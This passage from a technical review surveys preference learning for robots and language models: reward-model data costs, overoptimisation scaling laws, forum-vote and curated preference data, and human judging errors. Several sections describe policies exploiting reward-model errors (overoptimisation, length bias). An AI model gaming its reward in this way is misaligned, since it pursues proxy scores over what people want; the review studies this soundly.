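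No human judges supplied the training comparisons. A program built them from the recordings using three rules:

- A successful run beats a failed run at the same task.
- A run that matches the instruction beats a run of some other task.
- A video that plays forwards beats the same video with part of it rewound.

Comparisons make failed runs usable. In a successful run, the program can treat progress as rising steadily from 0 to 1. Nobody can say how far along a robot was when it dropped a cup, but that run is still worse than one in which it didn't.

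The researchers tested this on 976 recordings from places that were not in the training data, including three kinds of body that were also absent from it. They measured how well the model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs by subtracting the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. A model trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64. If there were no ties, a score of 0.31 would mean about 66% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 would mean 82%. A smaller network without the vision-language pretraining scored 0.01, so most of the ability to handle new scenes depends on knowledge from general images and text.

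Robometer also trained a real robot. An existing policy's success rate on one task rose from 20% to 85% after at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards. With RoboReward, a rival model that grades runs from 1 to 5, the rate reached 55%. On a two-stage task, the rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. On a type of arm absent from the training data, policies that learned from recordings with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

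People answered no comparisons for any of these tasks, and only had to reset the scene. But a short instruction could describe each task, and camera images could show whether it was done. The instruction supplied much of the information that comparisons provide elsewhere, though it would not specify how roughly someone is willing to have their crockery handled.

Fine-tuning could add that kind of detail. On a separate collection of 11,000 robot successes and failures, fine-tuning Robometer produced a ranking score of 0.80, compared with 0.10 for the original vision-language model fine-tuned on the same data. This strongly suggests that experience of judging other tasks carries over, though the experiment didn't use human preferences. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) notes that training a model on both pairwise preferences and scores gives it conflicting signals, because the preferences often contradict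 the ranking implied by the scores.

An independent test was less favourable. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. Robometer's ranking score was 0.47, compared with 0.70 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model with no special training for the task. Robometer was fairly good at giving failed runs low final scores but much worse at following a run from moment to moment. When the robot lost progress, Robometer's estimate dropped only 26% of the time, and only 18% of the drops it reported were real.

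None of the 27 evaluators tracked lost progress reliably. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the best ones are good enough to select or filter whole runs, but not to reward a policy at every step, because the policy will learn to exploit the errors. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues did use step-by-step rewards, and their robot improved. So a reward with these faults can work for a short task and 45 minutes of training, but this result doesn't show whether it would work for much longer training.

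### Whether the cost has only moved

All of these methods except UBP2 depend on something prepared in advance:

| Source of knowledge | Comparisons per new task | Judge | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten earlier tasks | 200–2,500, or 36–100 | Simulated, or people | Known rewards and working policies |
| Learned feature | 100 | People | Four features and suitable inputs |
| Learned physics | 500–10,000 | Simulated | Nothing |
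| Reward-free recordings | 200–2,000 | Mostly simulated | Varied recordings of the same robot |
| General reward model | 0 | None | A million recordings and a pretrained model |

The savings on new tasks have to be weighed against the comparisons used in pretraining. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on 25 variations of each of ten tasks, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in total. People would need about 1,670 hours to answer that many. Going by the budgets above, the method saves an average of about 15,500 comparisons on each new task. If people had labelled the pretraining data, it would take about 97 new tasks to save as many comparisons as pretraining used.

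A program computed the labels, which took almost no human time. Most of the work was in the ten hand-written rewards and the scripted policies that could already do the ten tasks. Needing those rewards is a drawback for a method meant to avoid writing rewards, but it can still be worthwhile because they have to be written only once. Saving 15,500 comparisons on a new task saves about 17 hours of human time, so if each reward took a 40-hour week to write, the time saved would match the time spent writing them after about 23 new tasks. Hejna and Sadigh also suggest avoiding known rewards by counting runs by a door-opening policy as better at opening doors than runs by other policies.

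The objection applies less to reward-free recordings. They take robot time and computing power, but nobody has to judge them, and one set can serve every task for the same robot.

A more serious problem is that a new task may depend on something the earlier ones never involved. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better than adapting when a task is very unlike the earlier ones. Robometer has no direct access to contact forces or grip firmness, so it can't reward gentle handling over rough handling until the damage is visible. In the tests by Liang, Lin and colleagues, the evaluators had particular trouble with objects placed in the wrong spot, because a model that doesn't check the placement against the instruction counts it as progress.

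If the model's inputs don't include the missing quantity, as in the driving study, comparisons cannot help until somebody adds a sensor or a measurement. If the model receives the quantity but no earlier task rewarded it, comparisons can still teach it, though this may take as many comparisons as starting from scratch. The published experiments don't distinguish these cases well, and most of them use simulated teachers that reward the usual things, such as reaching a target.

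Researchers could settle the question by measuring how the number of comparisons that pretraining saves changes as new tasks become less familiar. They would pretrain one reward model on many tasks and then give it three new ones: a familiar object with a new target, an unfamiliar object with a familiar kind of goal, and a task that depends on a quantity no earlier task had rewarded. The third could be carrying a full cup without tilting it, if the robot can sense tilt. People not involved in the research would answer comparisons until the policy succeeded in, say, 80% of attempts. The researchers would also train a second reward model from scratch, with the same inputs and robot time.

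If the pretrained model needed only a twentieth of the answers even for the cup, the objection about missing features would fail for anything the robot can sense. If it needed a twentieth of the answers for the new target but no fewer for the cup, prior experience would mainly help with variations on old tasks, and each new kind of preference would still require thousands of answers. The researchers should also record the hours spent writing rewards, collecting demonstrations and labelling data for pretraining. Dividing those hours by the hours saved on each new task would show how many tasks a robot has to learn before the time saved equals the time spent on preparation.

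## What more comparisons buy for language models

Language models are the largest case in which preference learning has worked. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, and nobody has a formula for a good one. But language models also have a bigger head start than any robot, because pretraining on huge amounts of text gives them features for things like tone, topic and grammar before anyone compares two replies.

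### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 further.

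A ranking of four replies contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the dataset had between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These counts overstate the dataset's information because pairs from the same ranking overlap. A ranking of nine replies provides at most 18.5 bits, rather than the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could provide.

The contractors preferred replies from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Some of this gain came from training on sample answers rather than from the comparisons.

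OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks that are mostly easy to grade automatically. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models nearly 80% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such prompts were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This is the clearest sign of what pretraining contributed. The comparisons taught the model to follow instructions, but it must have learned about code and other languages during pretraining.

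In a separate test, reward models predicted 72% of the choices of contractors whose answers they had trained on, and 70% of other contractors' choices. A reward model could in principle do better than this, even though two contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every contractor gives the majority answer with the same probability, 73% agreement implies a probability of about 84%, so a perfect reward model would be right about 84% of the time. A year later, Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reported that reward-model accuracy kept rising with each batch of human comparisons and had not levelled off.

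### Overoptimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want. Training a policy harder against it eventually stops improving the replies and then makes them worse, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with a simulated teacher, a fixed "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

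They used KL divergence to measure how far a policy had moved from the starting policy. It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy shifts towards replies that the starting policy rarely gave. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, where a program draws n replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

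With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, true reward rises in proportion to d at first, peaks at d = α/2β, and then falls. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at a divergence of 4, which best-of-n sampling reaches when n is about 150. At a divergence of 16, the policy would be no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

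Two kinds of error are probably involved. If the proxy is the true reward plus random noise, the highest-scoring replies are partly good and partly lucky. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, for example, only half of the apparent gain is real. But noise like this would only slow the improvement. A fall in the true reward must have another cause, most likely that the policy reaches replies unlike those in the comparisons. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit.

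More comparisons reduced overoptimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that they all improved, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula relating the gain to the amount of data. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but reusing the same ones four times did not.

Under their formula, splitting training into k rounds and fitting a new reward model to fresh comparisons before each one raises the final reward by βd ln k, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round. This offsets the kind of error that makes true reward fall, but not the random noise. Production systems now rarely use only one round, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Dropping the separate reward model, as DPO does, doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model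 Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to such methods, with win rates in place of the gold score.

### The square root of a logarithm

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the missing formula for the amount of data. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the limit on how far the policy may move, then the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

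√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a larger budget only makes overoptimisation more likely when there are few comparisons, and extra comparisons are wasted when the budget is small.

The formula comes from a simple model of selection. Imagine a large pool of possible replies whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each reply is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p = 1 means full overlap between prompts: every reply that somebody has judged is a candidate for every prompt. A judge compares M pairs, and the policy then picks one suitable reply. There are two limits on how good that reply can be:

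1. *The data.* M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and about 2pM of those are suitable. The answers provide no information about any other reply, so the policy can't do better than the best of those 2pM. On average, the best of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.
2. *The budget.* Picking the best of N replies uses a divergence of slightly less than ln N. A budget of K therefore allows a search through roughly e^K replies, the best of which is about σ√(2K) above the mean. The full proof covers every possible policy, not only this one.

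Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to these limits. The judge compares every pair among √(2M) replies once, which takes about M comparisons and ranks them all. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable reply. For large M and K, its gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. The result also holds for judges who make Bradley–Terry errors, given enough comparisons.

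Suppose the budget is large enough not to matter and p = 1. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 6.4 to 12.6, so the gain rises by a factor of √(12.6/6.4), or 1.40. That is 500 times the data for a 40% larger gain. The exact upper limit replaces M with 1 + 2pM, which changes the figures slightly:

| Comparisons | Limit at p = 1 | Limit at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 2.3σ |
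| 30,000 | 4.7σ | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ |
| 30 million | 6.0σ | 5.2σ |

More data helps most when answers about one prompt provide little information about other prompts. With p = 0.01, the same 500-fold increase raises the limit by 84%, though from a lower starting point.

A small gap in reward, a factor of √2, corresponds to a very large gap in the number of comparisons. With a budget of 8 and full overlap, the upper limit stops rising at about 1,500 comparisons, while the ranking method would keep improving until about 4.4 million. The theory therefore gives the shape of the curve but is little help in deciding how many comparisons to collect.

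Aouad and colleagues had a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters compare 300 pairs of replies to each of 1,000 varied prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts by best-of-N sampling, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score it reached.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. For the larger proxies, the √(log M) curve explained 97% to 99%. When Bradley–Terry errors reversed about a third of the labels, it still explained roughly 95% for the two smaller proxies. This is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, at least with a simulated teacher, but there are reasons not to conclude much more from it.

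- A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy nearly as well, at 99.0%. Under that formula each further 500-fold increase would add the same amount, while under the square root the next one would add only about three-quarters as much as the last.
- Each fitted curve has a free starting level, so a good fit doesn't confirm the 40% figure, which requires the gain to be strictly proportional to √(log M).
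- The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts rose together.
- In the theory, comparisons provide no information about replies that nobody has judged. In the experiment, every test reply was new, and the proxies could only have succeeded by generalising.

The last of these matters most for the question of dimension. The selection model has no shared features, whereas a linear reward with d weights applies to every reply once the weights are known. Real reward models are somewhere in between. The theory may still describe them if each "reply" in the pool stands for a type of reply, but nobody has tested that interpretation. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

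### Fifteen million votes

Forum votes provide real human preferences in far larger numbers than paid contractors can. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as the better one. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on other datasets. The effect of more data depended on what the test measured:

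| Kind of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors or irrelevant answers | Improves | Improves | Improves |
| Objective: picking the correct answer in maths, code or science | No improvement | Mixed | Improves |
| Subjective: predicting which reply people or an AI judge liked | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Loss on the adversarial tests fell as a power law in the amount of data, with no sign of leveling off. These tests target flaws that a policy could exploit during training, so the improvement is more valuable than a rise in average accuracy would suggest.

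Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results mainly to style. Early in training, the reward model picked the winner 82% of the time when the better answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter. Accuracy then stayed about level when the longer answer was better and rose when the shorter one was. Larger models and more data thus weakened the preference for length, but some of the human and AI judges in the subjective tests favour long replies. After adjusting for length and formatting, the 72-billion model looked better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests. Even then, the results did not improve with more data, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. People also disagree about what they like, and if two communities have different tastes, no number of votes from one can predict the other's.

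The votes were still useful as preparation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion model on three smaller preference datasets, with and without the forum training. The table gives accuracy on a coding test and on real users' choices between chatbots:

| Fine-tuning data | Coding: without, with votes | Users' choices: without, with votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | 70.5%, 78.8% | 64.8%, 66.7% |
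| 100,000 pairs | 75.0%, 79.5% | 65.1%, 66.9% |
| 800,000 pairs | 82.3%, 82.4% | 68.1%, 68.9% |

Training on 7,000 pairs plus the votes gave better results on both tests than training on 100,000 pairs alone. By 800,000 pairs, the advantage had nearly disappeared. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in more than size, but it suggests that cheap comparisons from elsewhere can replace a large number of expensive ones. The votes even helped predict users' choices, one of the subjective tests on which training on forum data alone had not improved with more data.

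### Why curation matters more than volume

StackExchange was also the best of three sources. A reward model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 84% on a standard benchmark, compared with 77% for the same number from Reddit and 69% for Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone did nearly as well as pairs from the whole site, even on tests of general preferences.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that adding more preference pairs may not improve a reward model if the pairs are uncurated. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets, most of which had labels from AI models. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data did not improve on the initial reward model. Adding more curated pairs, however, kept helping. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million, were enough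 for a model with eight billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

Random labelling mistakes probably don't explain the failure. If 40% of labels were wrong at random, a close comparison would keep about (1 − 0.8)², or 4%, of its information, so 12 million pairs would still be worth about 480,000 clean ones. Aouad and colleagues' proxies also kept improving with a third of their labels reversed. More likely, the uncurated labels were wrong in consistent ways, or the pairs had little to do with what the benchmarks test.

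To curate the data, people first checked a small set of pairs by hand. AI models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples and concentrating on the kinds that the current reward model got wrong. Finally, the program filtered the remaining millions of pairs automatically, keeping those whose labels agreed with the reward models trained so far and sending doubtful ones to the AI judges.

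Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately in the first round. Curation by AI models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies added 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants, they added 3.2. A careful judgment was therefore worth several hasty ones, so a budget based only on the number of comparisons leaves out differences in their quality.

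These scores measure how well a reward model picks the better reply, not how a trained policy behaves. Liu and colleagues themselves note that gains on the most popular benchmark often don't carry over to others, and Tien and colleagues' robots behaved badly even though their reward models were very accurate.

### Whether slow returns mean failure

An earlier result looks worse for preference learning. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scales less well than pretraining. They trained policies on more than 200,000 mathematics, code and chat prompts. Scores on most reasoning tests rose quickly and then barely moved, even though the reward model's scores kept climbing. Larger policies also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, reasoning scores improved by an average of 4.4% for a nine-billion-parameter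 policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

This plateau came from giving the policy more prompts, which adds optimisation against a fixed reward model but no new judgments. It therefore doesn't show that more preference data brings little benefit, although *Efficient Exploration at Scale* cites it as evidence for that. Gao and colleagues' curves predict that such optimisation will stop working, and *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding newly collected prompts during policy training even made performance worse. When Hou and colleagues gave the reward model more training data instead, it got steadily better at picking correct solutions to mathematics problems, and new problems helped more than additional solutions to the same problems. The labels in that test marked answers as right or wrong, so it is only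 indirect evidence about preferences.

The smaller gains for larger policies aren't necessarily a failure either. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger policy gained less from the same reward model, but it did not overoptimise any sooner. Its replies were better to begin with, so there was less to correct.

The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found mainly means that the first comparisons produce most of the gain. If a careful comparison takes a minute, 600 take 10 hours and 300,000 take 5,000 hours. By their formula, taken literally, the first 10 hours produce 71% of the final gain. The true share could be lower, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to learn much.

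Part of the slowness also comes from measuring gains in standard deviations. If rewards are normally distributed, the starting policy would match or beat a reply two standard deviations above average about once in 44 attempts. For a reply 2.8 standard deviations above average, a 40% larger gain, it would do so about once in 390. Each further gain in quality is therefore harder to find, however good the reward model is.

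An average gain can hide serious faults, though. Suppose a reward model goes wrong on a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 prompts. Fixing the fault would hardly change the average, so the curve would look flat whether or not the fault remained. Among 300,000 comparisons on random prompts, about 30 would involve that kind of request. Developers who knew about the fault could collect 30 such comparisons in half an hour, but for faults nobody has noticed, they still need either a large number of comparisons or a method for finding the faults.

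## Whether people can tell similar alternatives apart

A comparison provides no information about the reward if the person judging can't tell which option is better. People guess most often when two options are nearly alike, and several methods for choosing comparisons tend to pick such pairs.

### Errors on close pairs

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) measured how people's accuracy in comparing two clips depends on the gap in true return between them. Judges watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, such as a two-legged "cheetah" that had to run as fast as possible, and made 60 comparisons for each size of gap. Their choices matched the true return less often when the gap was smaller.

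In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test but let judges skip pairs. The test used a two-legged walker and a robot arm that turned a dial or hammered a nail. The gaps in return within pairs were 300, 100 and 10 for the arm and 30, 10 and 1 for the walker. With larger gaps, judges skipped fewer pairs and got more of the rest right.

The judges in both tests were the researchers themselves, and their instructions ranked the criteria. For the walker, they were to look first at stability, then at speed, then at posture, which is close to the formula for the true reward. People with only a rough idea of the task would probably do worse. Both tests were also small. With 60 answers, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the tests show that accuracy falls but not exactly how fast.

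The contractors in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments had no experience of reinforcement learning, and they mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. The researchers tested the effect of such mistakes using simulated teachers with various error rates. Error rates of 5–10% had little effect in most games but did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so few comparisons provide information about the reward, and a wrong answer to one of those probably does more harm.

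Missing a small difference is often harmless. In Q\*bert, the contractors' answers didn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two, but the learned reward still followed the score over longer stretches of play. In Enduro, a simulated teacher picked a winner even when two clips differed by a single point. The reward model never learned many of these preferences, and its loss stayed at more than four times the theoretical minimum. But it did learn that crashes are bad, and the agent played well.

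### What makes robot videos hard to compare

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moves a can from one table to another, and then interviewed them. Many had trouble deciding what to look for. One participant thought at first that the robot must not knock the can over, but cared less about collisions after seeing it pick up a fallen can, so that person's early and late answers followed different standards. People also missed details, such as a slight bump between the can and the table, and no video shows how hard the gripper squeezes. Boredom was also a problem. One participant called the work "incredibly tedious", although the session took about 15 minutes on average.

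The researchers then built a labelling tool that starts with varied pairs, marks key moments such as collisions, charts unusual features of each run and occasionally repeats a pair to check consistency. They tested it with 42 people, who each judged 105 pairs. People using the tool gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those using ordinary side-by-side videos. The tool's users also found the work less boring, but took 39% longer.

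If every answer is a choice between two options and mistakes are independent, 79% consistency implies an error rate of about 12%, because 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79. By the same calculation, 89% consistency implies an error rate of about 6%. The most information an answer can provide then rises by 43%, from 0.47 to 0.67 bits, which is only slightly more than the percentage increase in time. The tool is therefore most useful when robot runs are scarcer than human hours. People can also be consistent without being accurate, for example if they overlook the same collision twice.

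### Informative questions and answerable ones

Active querying can make these problems worse when it selects the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, because those pairs can be the most similar ones. Mu, Luan and colleagues prove that disagreement rises as the true gap between two segments' returns shrinks, assuming that each model estimates a segment's return as the true value plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and equally large for every segment. Each model converts its two estimates into a probability that the first segment wins. The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest when the returns are equal, so errors change the probability most there. When the gap is large, all the models predict a probability near 100% that the better segment wins, despite their errors.

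Their approximation is

disagreement ≈ μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t)

where μ is the average predicted probability and t is a constant that grows with the size of the errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, t is about 1.34:

| True gap in return | Average prediction | Disagreement (variance) | Chance that a Bradley–Terry judge errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.063 | 48% |
| 1 | 68% | 0.055 | 27% |
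| 3 | 90% | 0.022 | 5% |
| 5 | 98% | 0.006 | 0.7% |

A program that maximizes disagreement would choose the pair in the top row, where the judge's choice is almost random. A program that maximizes information gain avoids some of these pairs because it subtracts the judge's own indecision.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for clips that look alike. A network gives two nearly identical clips nearly the same score, so its errors mostly cancel when the scores are compared. If the errors had a correlation of 0.99, the disagreement in the top row would fall from 0.063 to about 0.001. The result therefore applies to pairs that look different but earn about the same reward, such as a fast, stumbling run and a slower, steady one. People can see the difference in such pairs but find them hard to judge because they have to weigh speed against stability.

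Experiments with simulated teachers show that choosing pairs by disagreement tends to select close ones. Mu, Hu and colleagues used a teacher that skips pairs whose returns are too close. When a method called OPRL chose pairs by disagreement, the teacher could judge only 13% of them on the hammering task and 16% on the walking task. With a method that didn't use disagreement, it could judge 50% and 36%.

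Even so, OPRL produced better policies than the ordinary method on all nine tasks. It succeeded in 15% of hammering attempts, while the ordinary method almost never succeeded, even though OPRL received only about a quarter as many answers. A few informative answers can evidently be more useful than many easy ones. The size of the advantage is unclear because the paper gives the ordinary method's success rate at turning a dial as 14% in one table and 57% in another.

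### Letting people decline

The simplest remedy is to let judges answer "equal" or "cannot compare", as Ibarz and colleagues did. The program then trains on ties but not on pairs that judges can't compare.

The distinction between "equal" and "cannot compare" matters because a real tie means that the gap in value is small. If the judge failed to see a difference, recording a tie trains the reward model to treat that difference as having no value. Suppose a robot sets down two cups, one gently and one hard enough to crack it, and the camera angle hides the crack. The accurate answer would be "cannot compare", since the two outcomes are not equal.

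A judge who skips a pair has still spent time watching the clips, and a program that keeps choosing unanswerable pairs can use up most of its allotted queries without learning anything. Skipping also works only if people recognise when they are guessing. In the can-moving study, people with the ordinary interface were less consistent than those with the tool, but they weren't significantly less confident.

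### Choosing pairs that look different

A program can also avoid close pairs in the first place. In S-EPOA, the robot practises before anyone answers a question. It learns a range of "skills", and the program rewards it for making the movements of each skill distinct from those of the others. The program then scores each possible comparison between two skills:

score = (1 + difference in the skills' predicted returns) × (1 + ensemble disagreement)

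Both quantities run from 0 to 1. A pair with maximum disagreement but no difference in return scores 2, while a pair with 0.5 on each scores 2.25, so the program selects the second pair for a person to compare.

Mu, Luan and colleagues tested S-EPOA with a simulated teacher that answers at random when the returns of the two full runs are close. The share of pairs the teacher could tell apart rose from 33% to 48% for the cheetah and from 24% to 46% for a two-legged runner. For a four-legged robot, it rose only from 36% to 38% for walking and from 25% to 29% for running, so the teacher was still guessing on most pairs. S-EPOA also learned faster than competing methods from a teacher that never guessed, so its advantage can't come entirely from avoiding mistakes. The varied behaviour from pretraining probably explains part of it.

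CLARIFY works with recorded behaviour, so the robot can't practise new skills. It uses the skipped questions as training data instead:

1. A network converts each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives it a position on a kind of map.
2. Training moves two segments apart if the judge could choose between them, and together if the judge skipped the pair.
3. Training also places preferred segments near other preferred segments, and rejected ones near other rejected ones.
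4. The program favours pairs at distances where judges have usually given clear answers. Among these, it asks about the pairs with the highest disagreement.

The simulated teacher could answer 63% of the pairs for hammering and 47% for walking, far more than when pairs were chosen by disagreement alone. But always choosing the clearest pairs cut the success rate from 78% to 61% for turning a dial and from 68% to 49% for sweeping an object into a target area. Mu, Hu and colleagues suggest that the clearest pairs were too similar to each other to teach the model much.

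They also compared CLARIFY with OPRL using human answers on the walking task. Each method had three runs of 100 comparisons:

| Result | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people judged | 63% | 53% |
| Correct answers among those | 87% | 67% |
| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |

If the mistakes were random, 100 questions provided at most 28 bits of information with CLARIFY and 4 with OPRL. These figures exaggerate CLARIFY's advantage, because the answers to clearer pairs are also easier to predict. The researchers again judged the clips themselves, and they did only three runs on one task. Both policies also earned much less than those trained on 200 simulated answers, which earned 796 and 646. Some of that gap must come from having half as many questions.

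The human answers also suggest that people guess when they should skip. The simulated teacher could judge only 47% of CLARIFY's pairs and 16% of OPRL's on this task, but people answered 63% and 53%. If people were always right on the pairs the simulated teacher could judge and guessed at random on the others they answered, their accuracy would be 87% for CLARIFY and 65% for OPRL, almost exactly what the researchers measured. The figures come from separate runs, so the close match may be partly luck. If people do guess this way, a skip button removes only some of the guesses, and choosing better pairs remains important.

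*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a program that avoids many close pairs by asking only when it expects the answer to improve what the robot does next by more than a threshold. If two actions are about equally good, knowing which is slightly better would help little, so the program doesn't ask. In a driving simulation, 22 people rated their agreement that the car asked at important moments. The average was 5.3 out of 7 for this method and 4.0 for one that asked when it was most uncertain. The new method also asked roughly a fifth fewer questions.

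The driving study offered only five simple actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes. Myers and colleagues say people may find it much harder to compare the actions of a robot with many joints. They suggest showing both actions in a simulator and plan to filter out questions people can't easily answer.

### Tolerating wrong answers

People will answer some questions wrongly whatever the program asks. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that discards every candidate reward that conflicts with any answer, so a single wrong answer permanently eliminates the true reward.

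Xie and colleagues group the answers into batches and allow for some errors in each. With batches of ten and an allowance of 20%, they keep a candidate reward if it agrees with at least eight answers in each batch. They prove that this method always keeps the true reward if no batch contains more errors than the allowance.

They compared this cautious method with PEBBLE's way of learning rewards on three simulated tasks. The table gives the true reward that the robot earned, with PEBBLE's result first:

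| False answers | Swinging up a pole | Walking | Humanoid standing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 143, 138 | 444, 459 | 107, 135 |
| 10% | 101, 137 | 421, 441 | 86, 148 |
| 20% | 52, 131 | 402, 447 | 84, 118 |
| 30% | 43, 111 | 277, 417 | 69, 107 |

The cautious method was given the error rate, although setting the allowance to 30% when the true rate was 20% made little difference on the walking task. A more serious concern is that the experiments flipped a fixed share of the answers in each batch, whereas the number of human mistakes would vary. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches would contain more than two errors, and the guarantee would hold through ten batches only about 2% of the time. A larger allowance would help, but each batch would eliminate fewer candidates, so people would have to answer more questions.

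Human errors also cluster on close pairs, where they do less harm than errors spread at random. A wrong answer about a near tie eliminates the true reward but leaves others almost identical to it, while a wrong answer about a very uneven pair eliminates everything close to the truth. Errors on near ties therefore mostly waste questions, unless people consistently err in the same direction because they are judging something other than the reward in the clip.

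### Reward so far or prospects ahead

In the accuracy figures for robots, an answer counts as wrong if it conflicts with the reward summed over the clip. But people may also consider where the behaviour is leading. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal, and it starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split, although almost everyone would prefer the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the same argument with a pair of clips whose rewards also sum to −2 each.

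*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge by regret. When actions have predictable results, this is

regret = best possible return from the start − (return of the clip + best possible return from its end)

The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the other has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With this difference, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the first clip. A simulated teacher that sums the reward would skip the pair as a tie, because both clips total −2. Such teachers can therefore misidentify which questions are hard, as well as give wrong answers.

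The 2022 work found that regret fits human choices better, but summed reward remains the usual assumption. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says this is because learning a reward is simpler under that assumption and a lot of existing research depends on it. To use regret, a program has to re-estimate the best possible future return whenever the learned reward changes. Contrastive preference learning avoids this by learning the policy directly from people's answers.

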